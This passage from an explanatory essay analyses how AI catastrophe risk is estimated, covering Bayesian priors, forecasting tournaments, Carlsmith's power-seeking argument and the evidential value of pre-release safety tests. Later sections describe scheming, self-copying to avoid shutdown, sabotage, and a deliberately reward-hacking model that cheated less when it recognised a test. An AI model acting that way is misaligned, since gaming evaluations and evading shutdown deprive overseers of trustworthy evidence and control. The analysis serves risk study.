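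### How a reference class becomes a prior

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, modelled when someone will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The model treats the effort as a sequence of trials that each succeed or fail, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains. If each trial lasts a year and n years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next year is

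1 / (n + 1/f)

where f is the chance in the first year. This is the Beta update again. An f of 1 in 1,000 has the same effect as 1,000 imaginary years with one success among them.

Davidson's model concerns timelines, but the same arithmetic can illustrate a forecast of catastrophe. AI research got its name in 1956, so an assessor might count 70 years without an AI catastrophe and ask about the next 75. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the next m years is

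m / (n + m + 1/f − 1)

| First-year chance, f | Risk over 75 years, ignoring the record | Risk over the next 75 years, after 70 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 43% | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0075% | 0.0075% |

The 70 quiet years roughly halve the estimated risk for an assessor who started at 1 in 2, but make almost no difference for one who started at 1 in 1,000 or lower. The estimate ranges from under 0.01% to 51%, depending on f.

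An assessor usually gets f from a reference class. If the class is "new technologies", f is tiny, because people have invented thousands of technologies and none has wiped out humanity. If the class is "encounters between a species and a more intelligent one", f is much higher. Forecasters have also tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of these classes is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. ÓhÉigeartaigh makes a similar point in *Extinction of the human species*, that extinction from any cause would take events that either were very improbable in the past or have no precedent.

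The formula also assumes that every year is the same kind of trial. Each year without a catastrophe lowers the next year's estimated risk, so with an f of 1 in 100 the yearly risk falls from 1% in 1956 to 0.6% now. A falling risk is hard to believe when the AI of 1956 could barely prove simple theorems and today's systems can do a skilled person's work. If only the last ten years count as trials, the 31% in the table rises to 41%.

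But an f of 1 in 100 may be unjustifiably pessimistic. An assessor who used it in 1956 would have had to assign a 43% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2031, even though nobody at the time knew how to build a system that could cause one.

### Human survival as a base rate

Humanity's survival provides a much longer record, of about 200,000 years. If an assessor puts a flat prior on the yearly chance of extinction, which gives an f of 1 in 2, and counts all those years, the risk for the next 75 years is 0.04%. If the assessor counts only the 70 years of AI research, the risk is 51%. Changing only the date at which the count begins therefore changes the estimate about 1,400-fold.

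The longer record shows that volcanoes and asteroids rarely wipe out a species like ours, but it is a poor guide to the risk from AI because computers did not exist for almost all of that time.

Some researchers think the record misleads even about old dangers. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people can only ever find themselves in a world where no past catastrophe was fatal, so the deadliest events are missing from the record. They focus on natural hazards and give an example with a supervolcano. The chance of an eruption in a given period is one half, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an eruption happened, given that humans are still here, is

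(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

The true chance is 5.5 times this figure. The factor grows without limit as eruptions become deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had raised the same concern about disasters that could destroy the planet.

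Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the factor of 5.5 is the wrong quantity to use, because we don't know the chance of an eruption and have to infer it from the record and from the fact that we survived. The factor applies when the chance is already known. If we knew it was one half, we should expect survivors to find eruptions in only about 1 period in 11.

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose the geological record covers 11 periods with one eruption, which humans survived. Compare an eruption chance of 1 in 2 with one of 1 in 11:

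- Humans are about 281 times more likely to get through all 11 periods if the chance is 1 in 11.
- Among worlds where they do get through, a record with exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times more likely if the chance is 1 in 2.
- Together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1.

Ćirković and colleagues emphasise the second of these effects, but Thomas argues that the first outweighs it. The 10% survival chance cancels out of the final ratio, so the observed frequency is as good a guide to the underlying chance as it would be for a coin.

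Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches Earth from safety and could have seen humanity die out. The Martian and a human with the same geological data have the same evidence about volcanoes, so they should reach the same estimate. Thomas expects one step in this argument to be controversial, because some philosophers think that merely learning which observer you are can change the probability of hypotheses that affect how many observers there are. Thomas would rather not make ordinary reasoning about chances depend on that question. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum essay, also concludes that the simple frequency estimate is probably fine, though its author allows a high chance of having missed something.

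Thomas's reply is persuasive for anyone who accepts ordinary Bayesian updating, but it gives little support for using human survival as a base rate for AI catastrophe. It implies that our 200,000 years of survival are good evidence about the dangers present during that time, which for nearly all of it did not include AI. It also lets an assessor take the 70 years of AI research without a catastrophe at face value, but the table shows that those years provide little evidence.

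### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Researchers lack a usable base rate, so they have turned to people's judgement. The largest such exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and reported in July 2023. Its 169 participants were either experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts over short periods.

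The participants made their own forecasts, then revised them in teams over four stages and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good ones. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so the organisers paid people partly for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
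|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Forecasting closed a month before ChatGPT came out, so these numbers are now a historical record.

Estimates varied widely around the median in each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that the lowest quarter of estimates was too close to zero to see on the graph.

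The experts were not a random sample of AI researchers either. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 42% of the experts, from all fields, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This finding is quoted in the discussion under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

How a question is asked can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell about a million-fold. One of its employees thought the tournament's participants would be much less susceptible, since the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tenfold drop in the experts' estimate of 3% would have put it below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

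Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was only 0.24%. Better forecasters might worry less. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, which might be because they are a fairly small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. Hadshar and the institute leave both explanations open.

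### Why the two camps stayed apart

The experts and superforecasters hardly changed each other's minds in four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if everyone were updating like a Bayesian. They think it more likely that people were looking for evidence to confirm their views, in a setting where the outcome would not embarrass anyone soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which fits that explanation but would also fit a sincere belief that the danger will come late.

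The Forecasting Research Institute studied the disagreement more closely in April and May 2023. According to its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, it recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. It found the concerned group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

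The sceptics' median for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed.

They also agreed about much of the future. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

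The institute asked the participants to identify questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether an evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap.

The two groups started from assumptions that were close to reference classes. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came.

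Under the yearly formula, an assessor who forecasts 20% for the next 75 years after 70 quiet ones must have started with an f of about 1 in 230, and one who forecasts 0.12% must have started with about 1 in 62,000. The 70 quiet years are only 1.3 times more probable under the second prior than under the first, so the record is too little evidence to settle which forecast is right, although the two differ by a factor of more than 160.

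### What the forecasters missed about AI progress

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
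| Score on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, comprehension of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A realistic estimate is that these four results favour the experts' view of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of about 3. The ratio would be about 65 if the results were independent, but they largely reflect the same surprise, which is that language models improved quickly at many tasks at once.

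The superforecasters' own answers suggest that correcting their AGI timelines would raise their estimate of extinction risk about fourfold. In a survey after the tournament, those who replied gave a median of 0.225% for extinction by 2100, rising to 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. The higher figure is still below the 2% that the AI experts in the survey gave without any such condition. The correction could be larger if AGI arrives well before 2070, because the world would then live with it for longer before 2100. But most of the disagreement is about what happens once very capable AI exists, and scores on mathematics tests provide little evidence about that.

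Still, forecasters who expected slow AI progress because the world usually changes slowly may have used the same assumption to judge whether AI could kill everyone. This possibility is a good reason to trust the 1% estimate less, but it does not show what the estimate should be. The forecasters also did not underestimate change in every field. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

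Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-run risk, so the early results can't yet be used to judge which camp to believe about extinction.

The superforecasters have since raised their expectations for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated some questions the panel had answered nine months earlier. One question asked how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

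Both groups now give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, so the superforecasters no longer expect it later than the experts do. But the panel may have underestimated progress again. It predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person three to four hours. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached just over three hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

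The update contains no new estimate of extinction risk. Despite faster timelines, about 58% of the experts and 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record, and they argue that all three fail here. AI has nothing comparable to the evidence on asteroids, where astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and know enough physics to estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

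Their most original argument, about track records, involves two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates one-in-a-million risks 10,000-fold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, reliably detecting this exaggeration would take around 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score, both common measures of accuracy.

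They add that several pressures push estimates up. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also think an unsure forecaster will report the higher end of the plausible range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens.

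The point about selection is fair, and the tournament's sample supports it. The point about scoring is weaker. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of some event is equally likely to be one in a million or 2%. These beliefs imply that the event's probability is the average of the two, about 1%, and a decision about the risk should use that figure. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average, but suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a true belief.

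Track records are also a poor way to detect forecasters who underestimate rare risks. If a forecaster assigns a probability of one in a million to each of 100 independent events whose true probability is 1 in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that none of them happens and the forecaster looks excellent. If even one happened, the forecaster's score would fall sharply, but after human extinction nobody would be left to score the forecast.

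Karger and colleagues at the institute accept many of these limits, and acknowledge that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger defends the numbers as a starting point. He says both groups may be wrong, but without a reference set of probabilities it is harder for people in a policy debate to see where they disagree. This is a good defence of publishing the estimates, but a weaker defence of using 0.38% or 3% in a cost-benefit calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor do not ask forecasters to stop publishing them. They praise the tournament for publishing its reasoning, and are most critical of surveys that report an average without any.

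A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised the more serious objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. They say they left out the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk partly because they find those reasons less persuasive, but mainly because the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That may be a sound political principle, but it doesn't affect how likely a catastrophe is. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which needs as much evidence as the forecasts they reject.

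Distrusting the forecasts can raise a low estimate, as Ord and colleagues showed for risk reports in general. Suppose an official gives 90% credence to the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and 10% to 12%, a figure that a quarter of the AI experts met or exceeded. The average is 1.5%, and more than three-quarters of it comes from the figure the official trusts less. The official chose those weights without data, so the 1.5% is also mostly a prior. Assuming zero risk because the forecasts are unreliable would also be a prior, and a far more confident one.

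## Multi-step models of AI catastrophe

A single risk figure, such as the tournament's 0.38% or 3%, doesn't show the assumptions behind it. Some analysts therefore list the steps that would lead to an AI catastrophe, estimate the probability of each and multiply them, much as reactor engineers do. Their choices about which steps to include, how the steps depend on one another and how to summarise the uncertainty can each change the result severalfold.

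### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the best-known model of this kind. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, and that can make plans and understand what they would gain from power over people. The argument has six premises about what happens by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

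1. Such systems become possible and affordable (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
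6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible future (95%).

The product of the premises' probabilities is 5.1%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not quite fit the premises, and warns that the numbers are unstable. Low and high estimates for each premise gave overall probabilities from about 1% to 40%.

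In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but gave no new probabilities for the premises. Setting the first premise's probability to 100% would increase the product only to 7.9%. Faster AI progress can therefore explain the whole revision only if it also made some later premises more likely.

Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith, asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. The twelve who published theirs gave totals from 0.00002% to more than 77%. They included the researcher Ben Garfinkel, the philosopher David Thorstad and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters about the same premises, and their medians from May 2023 are in the last column.

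| Premise | Original | Garfinkel | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 30% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Harder to make safe | 40% | 15% | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 50% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 30% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
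| Product | 5.1% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

The breakdown shows where people disagree. The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, which doubles the product. But their answers to the last three cut it about 50-fold, mostly because they expected people to contain the damage. The gap is therefore mostly about whether people could stop systems that had already begun to seek power, rather than when powerful AI will arrive. It isn't only about forecasting, since the sixth premise concerns how bad an AI takeover would be, which is partly an ethical question.

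Thorstad's total is so low mainly because of two estimates, 0.1% for the third premise and 0.5% for the fifth, so a critic can easily see which figures to challenge. This is the best argument for breaking a claim into steps, and it holds even if the probability obtained by multiplying the steps together is untrustworthy.

### Six judgements, four answers

Suppose an analyst has no idea how likely any part of a model is and assigns each part a probability of 50%. The table shows what six such judgements imply in different arrangements, assuming the parts are independent.

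| Arrangement | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Six steps, all required | 1.6% |
| Two separate routes, each with three required steps | 23% |
| Three required steps, each of which can happen in two ways | 42% |
| Six separate routes, any one of which is enough | 98.4% |

The analyst claims the same ignorance in every row, but as with a flat prior, the answer depends on how the analyst describes the problem. The arrangement matters less if the parts depend on one another, and if all six are perfectly correlated, every row becomes 50%.

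Evidence can help choose between the rows. A step belongs in the product only if disaster cannot happen without it, and Carlsmith's steps do not quite meet that standard. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, but would be much less worried if any premise turned out false.

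### Steps that rise and fall together

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and an analyst thinks the probability of each step is equally likely to be 90% or 30%. The average for each step is then 60%. If the values vary independently from step to step, the average total risk is 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%.

But one underlying fact, such as how competently governments and companies respond to danger, might determine all six probabilities. The total risk is then 53% if every step is at 90%, and 0.07% if every step is at 30%. The average is 26.6%, more than five times the figure for independent steps.

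Multiplication still works in this second case if the analyst updates each step's probability on the earlier steps having happened, rather than using 60% throughout. The first step has a 60% chance. If it happens, the high values become three times as likely as the low ones, so the second step has a 75% chance. The remaining four steps have chances of 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, and the product of all six is 26.6%.

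Even when the steps are independent, the analyst has to choose how to summarise the result. The median risk is 2.0%, which occurs when three steps are at 90% and three at 30%. The mean is higher, at 4.7%, because a few combinations produce a much higher risk. In about one case in nine, at least five steps are at 90%, and those cases contribute more than half of the mean. An analyst could truthfully report either "probably 2% or less" or "4.7% on average".

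### Forty-two forecasts and 5,000 simulations

The 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* used a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. Respondents estimated the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that someone invents AGI and without the 2070 deadline. Multiplying the average estimates for the six steps gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI.

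The author then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used this method in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. More than half of the simulated results were below 3%, and the headline figure was 1.6%.

When the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, a low estimate for one step greatly reduces the total, and high estimates for the others cannot offset it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a total of 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% does not raise it. The author concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, although a small share of the simulations had risks above 50%.

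Critics objected that the simulation treats one person's answers as unrelated. One of them imagined an optimist who gives 10% to each of the six steps and a pessimist who gives 99%. Their overall probabilities of catastrophe are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation mixes their answers step by step, the average falls to 2.6%, because most of the simulated forecasters agree with the optimist about some steps and with the pessimist about others.

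The author replied that the correlations in the survey were fairly small, but also calculated the result without mixing different respondents' answers. The table shows both versions with two kinds of average. The headline figure is the geometric mean of odds, which is the nth root of the product of the odds from all n forecasts, so very small estimates pull it down strongly.

| Average | Answers mixed between respondents | Each respondent's answers kept together |
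|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Ordinary mean | 9.65% | 17.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the ordinary mean. Changing the kind of average raises the figure more, by six to eight times, so the headline estimate of 1.6% depends mostly on that choice. It also depends on a few very low answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised it to about 7%.

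The drop from 18.7% to 1.6% exaggerates the simulation's effect, because the 18.7% comes from a geometric average for each step. With ordinary averages, the product of the steps is 9.7%, almost the same as the ordinary mean of the simulations, since mixing answers at random cannot change the expected product. The simulation shows how widely the totals spread, but it gives no reason to lower the average.

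A decision-maker who has to act now needs the ordinary mean. In 7.6% of the simulations, the risk of catastrophe was above 35%. If each simulation represents a possible world, these alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability, so the overall probability cannot be 1.6%. The author defended the geometric mean as a standard way to combine forecasts. This is reasonable for pooling the opinions of 42 people, but most of the 5,000 simulated forecasts mix different people's estimates into a forecast that nobody believed.

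The spread of results is useful when the decision-maker can learn more before acting. The author compares this to buying a house in an area where the average risk of fire is 10% a year. A builder then explains that a bad electrician wired some of the houses, which have a 50% risk, while the others have a 1% risk. The 10% is still the right figure for pricing a year's insurance if nobody can tell which kind of house it is, but the buyer should try to find out who wired it before deciding. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* similarly recommends much more research into whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and the objections to its headline claim don't undermine this advice.

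### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, recommends against this style of reasoning altogether and calls it the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

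Yudkowsky thinks that people who use the method tend to make three mistakes:

- They do not update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened.
- They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome.
- They avoid probabilities near 100%, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

Ten stages at 80% each give 11%, for example, and twenty give 1%. A motivated sceptic has every reason to keep adding stages.

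Some of the AI forecasts fit this pattern. The respondents to *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gave a 23.2% chance of catastrophe when asked directly, but multiplying the steps gave 18.7%. For the self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Kokotajlo's direct estimate was about one and a half times the product of his steps, and the superforecasters' was about five times the product of theirs. But a direct estimate is not necessarily more accurate, and part of the difference may come from catastrophes that the steps leave out. The superforecasters' product also multiplies medians from different people, so it may not match any one person's view.

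Carlsmith anticipated this objection and tried a version with only three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. This is only weakly reassuring, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Carlsmith also points out that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen.

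Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that future doctors will revive people frozen after death. Kaufman responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) and in a note added to Yudkowsky's post. According to the note, the probabilities already assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and the suggested alternative routes were much less likely. Kaufman also wanted more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. Another commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, had used the method all the time.

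A third commenter thought Kaufman had probably still made the first mistake. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a customer's freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, one likely reason would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make nearly all the later steps more likely. Few people would remember to adjust for this at each of roughly 30 steps.

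Nobody in this dispute denies that multiplying is correct when every step is required and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Silver's forecast is a single example, chosen because it failed, so it is weak evidence of how often the method fails. The criticism is still a good reason to ask forecasters for a direct estimate as well, and to have them explain any large difference between that estimate and the multiplied one.

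### Many routes to disaster

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that a multi-step model should list the steps required for survival rather than for catastrophe. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022), he argues that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that humanity can avoid them only by following a narrow course. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. As one of the twelve reviewers, he replaced the six premises with three, to which he assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, and his overall estimate was the highest in the group.

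MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses a similar structure for part of its case. It argues that AI capable of science and engineering could quickly outperform humans through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. This is a good reason to give that step a high probability, but it does not make the later steps more likely, because people might still control a system that outperforms them.

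A list of separate routes to disaster can mislead as easily as a list of the steps it requires. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which slightly overestimating each of many routes inflates the total. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, the total chance of disaster is about 10%. If an analyst puts each route at 5%, which may still sound modest, the total is about 40%. The post adds that people rarely do this calculation openly and are more likely just to call the case for disaster "disjunctive", which gives readers no figures to check.

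The routes may also affect one another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) warns that protecting against one of the several ways AI could go badly can make another worse. For example, restricting the most advanced models to governments and trusted companies may prevent some disasters but also concentrates power.

For example, suppose there is a 20% chance of disaster from misuse and an independent 5% chance that a small group uses AI to seize power. The total risk is 24%. Restrictions that cut the misuse risk to 5% would reduce the total to about 10% if the risk of a seizure of power stayed the same. But if the restrictions also raise that risk to 15%, the total is about 19%. An analyst who keeps it at 5% will be too optimistic about the policy, even if both original estimates were pessimistic.

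### Counting the ways an AI could go wrong

Another pessimistic argument is based on the number of possible goals. In a 2023 report, Carlsmith examined scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Almost any long-term goal might give a system a reason to do this, while far fewer goals would make it behave well for the reasons its developers intended. If training could produce any goal that leads to good behaviour, a scheming one might seem more likely. Carlsmith thought the large number of possible schemers was a reason to take the danger seriously, though he did not rely on an exact count.

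Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about ordinary neural networks. Of the ways a network could fit its training examples, vastly more fail on new examples than succeed, so someone counting them would expect trained networks to fail nearly always. In practice the networks often do well, so training is not equally likely to produce every such fit.

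Counting possibilities also gives different results depending on how the analyst groups them. Suppose 99 scheming goals and one honest goal would all lead to good behaviour in training. Without any evidence about how training works, the analyst gets a 99% chance of scheming by treating every goal as equally likely, or 50% by treating "schemer" and "honest system" as two equally likely types.

Belrose and Pope's reply is convincing against an argument that relies on counting alone, but it does not show that scheming is unlikely. An honest system and a competent schemer would both do well on new examples, so doing well hardly favours one over the other. Telling them apart would require evidence from situations where they behave differently, such as tests that a system does not recognise as tests.

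## Safety assessments of individual AI models

Developers test an AI model before they release it and can repeat the tests as often as they like, so an assessor has more data than forecasters of AI catastrophe do. But a dangerous model, meaning one that would do serious harm in some situation it could realistically encounter, may do as well on the tests as a safe one.

### What a passed test is worth

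Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes it 80% of the time. An assessor who starts with a 5% probability that the model is dangerous has prior odds of 1 to 19. A pass multiplies those odds by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, so the probability of danger falls only to 4.2%.

Passing a test like this gives little reassurance, but a failure would be more informative. A dangerous model is four times as likely to fail as a safe one, so a failure would raise the probability that the model is dangerous to 17%.

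Ten passes are stronger evidence of safety if the tests are independent, meaning that a dangerous model has a 20% chance of failing each one, whatever its other results. Each pass then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.84, and ten passes lower the probability to 0.9%. But if the tests share a blind spot, so that any model that passes one passes them all, the probability stays at 4.2%. As with correlated software tests, the number of passes matters less than how much the tests differ.

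### When models recognise tests

A model may pass a safety test because it behaves well everywhere, or because it recognises the test and behaves well there. Recognising the test weakens the evidence only if it improves the results of dangerous models more than those of safe ones.

Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time. A dangerous model passes at the same rate when it recognises that it is being tested, but only 65% of the time when it does not. The table starts from the same 5% prior.

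| How often dangerous models recognise tests | After one pass | After ten, if recognition varies from test to test | After ten, if some dangerous models recognise every test and the rest none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Half the time | 4.2% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Nine times in ten | 4.8% | 3.7% | 4.5% |

In the last column, more testing soon stops lowering the probability that the model is dangerous. If half of dangerous models recognise every test, that probability can't fall below about 2.6%, because those models produce the same test record as safe ones.

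Current models do notice tests. The *Risk Report* (February 2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covers Claude Opus 4.6. During testing, Opus 4.6 was about as likely as its predecessor to reason explicitly about whether it was in a test. This had a moderate effect on its behaviour, mainly on how readily it cooperated with harmful requests. Anthropic did not think this hid any important problem, because it had improved its tests and could examine the model's internal workings and its behaviour in pilot use.

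A later experiment bears more directly on the likelihood ratio. Anthropic trained a version of another model, Opus 4.8, to seek reward even by cheating, and gave it coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, in which the blogger thezvi quotes the company's August 2026 report at length, this version cheated significantly less when the setup presented the task as a test for cheating. It often reasoned that the test called for not cheating. The same change made no significant difference to the model before this training. The label therefore made the two models harder to tell apart, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. This single experiment used a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how common it is.

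Anthropic argued in August that a model's awareness that it is being tested only partly undermines the company's safety assessments. thezvi replied that this awareness undermines them much more if the model is dangerous. That is the right case to consider, because calculating the risk requires the probability that a dangerous model would pass, which can't be estimated from evidence that recognizing tests barely affects well-behaved models.

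Training can weaken a test in a similar way. If a developer trains a model on the test scenarios, or keeps adjusting it until it passes, a dangerous model becomes more likely to pass. Anthropic says it used none of the February test scenarios in training and generated many of them anew for each run. This addresses the most obvious form of the problem, but a company that knows what it will measure can still tailor the model to the test in subtler ways.

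### What a "very low" verdict rests on

The February report rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by distorting safety research. Much of the argument concerns whether Opus 4.6 has "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which it would pursue consistently across many situations. Anthropic makes three main claims about this, which correspond closely to the parts of Bayes' rule.

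| Claim | Part of Bayes' rule | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained this way are unlikely to have such goals | Prior | Record of earlier models, training methods, difficulty of producing such a model on purpose |
| The assessment found no evidence of such goals | Data | Simulated scenarios, examination of the model's internals, pilot use, outside testing |
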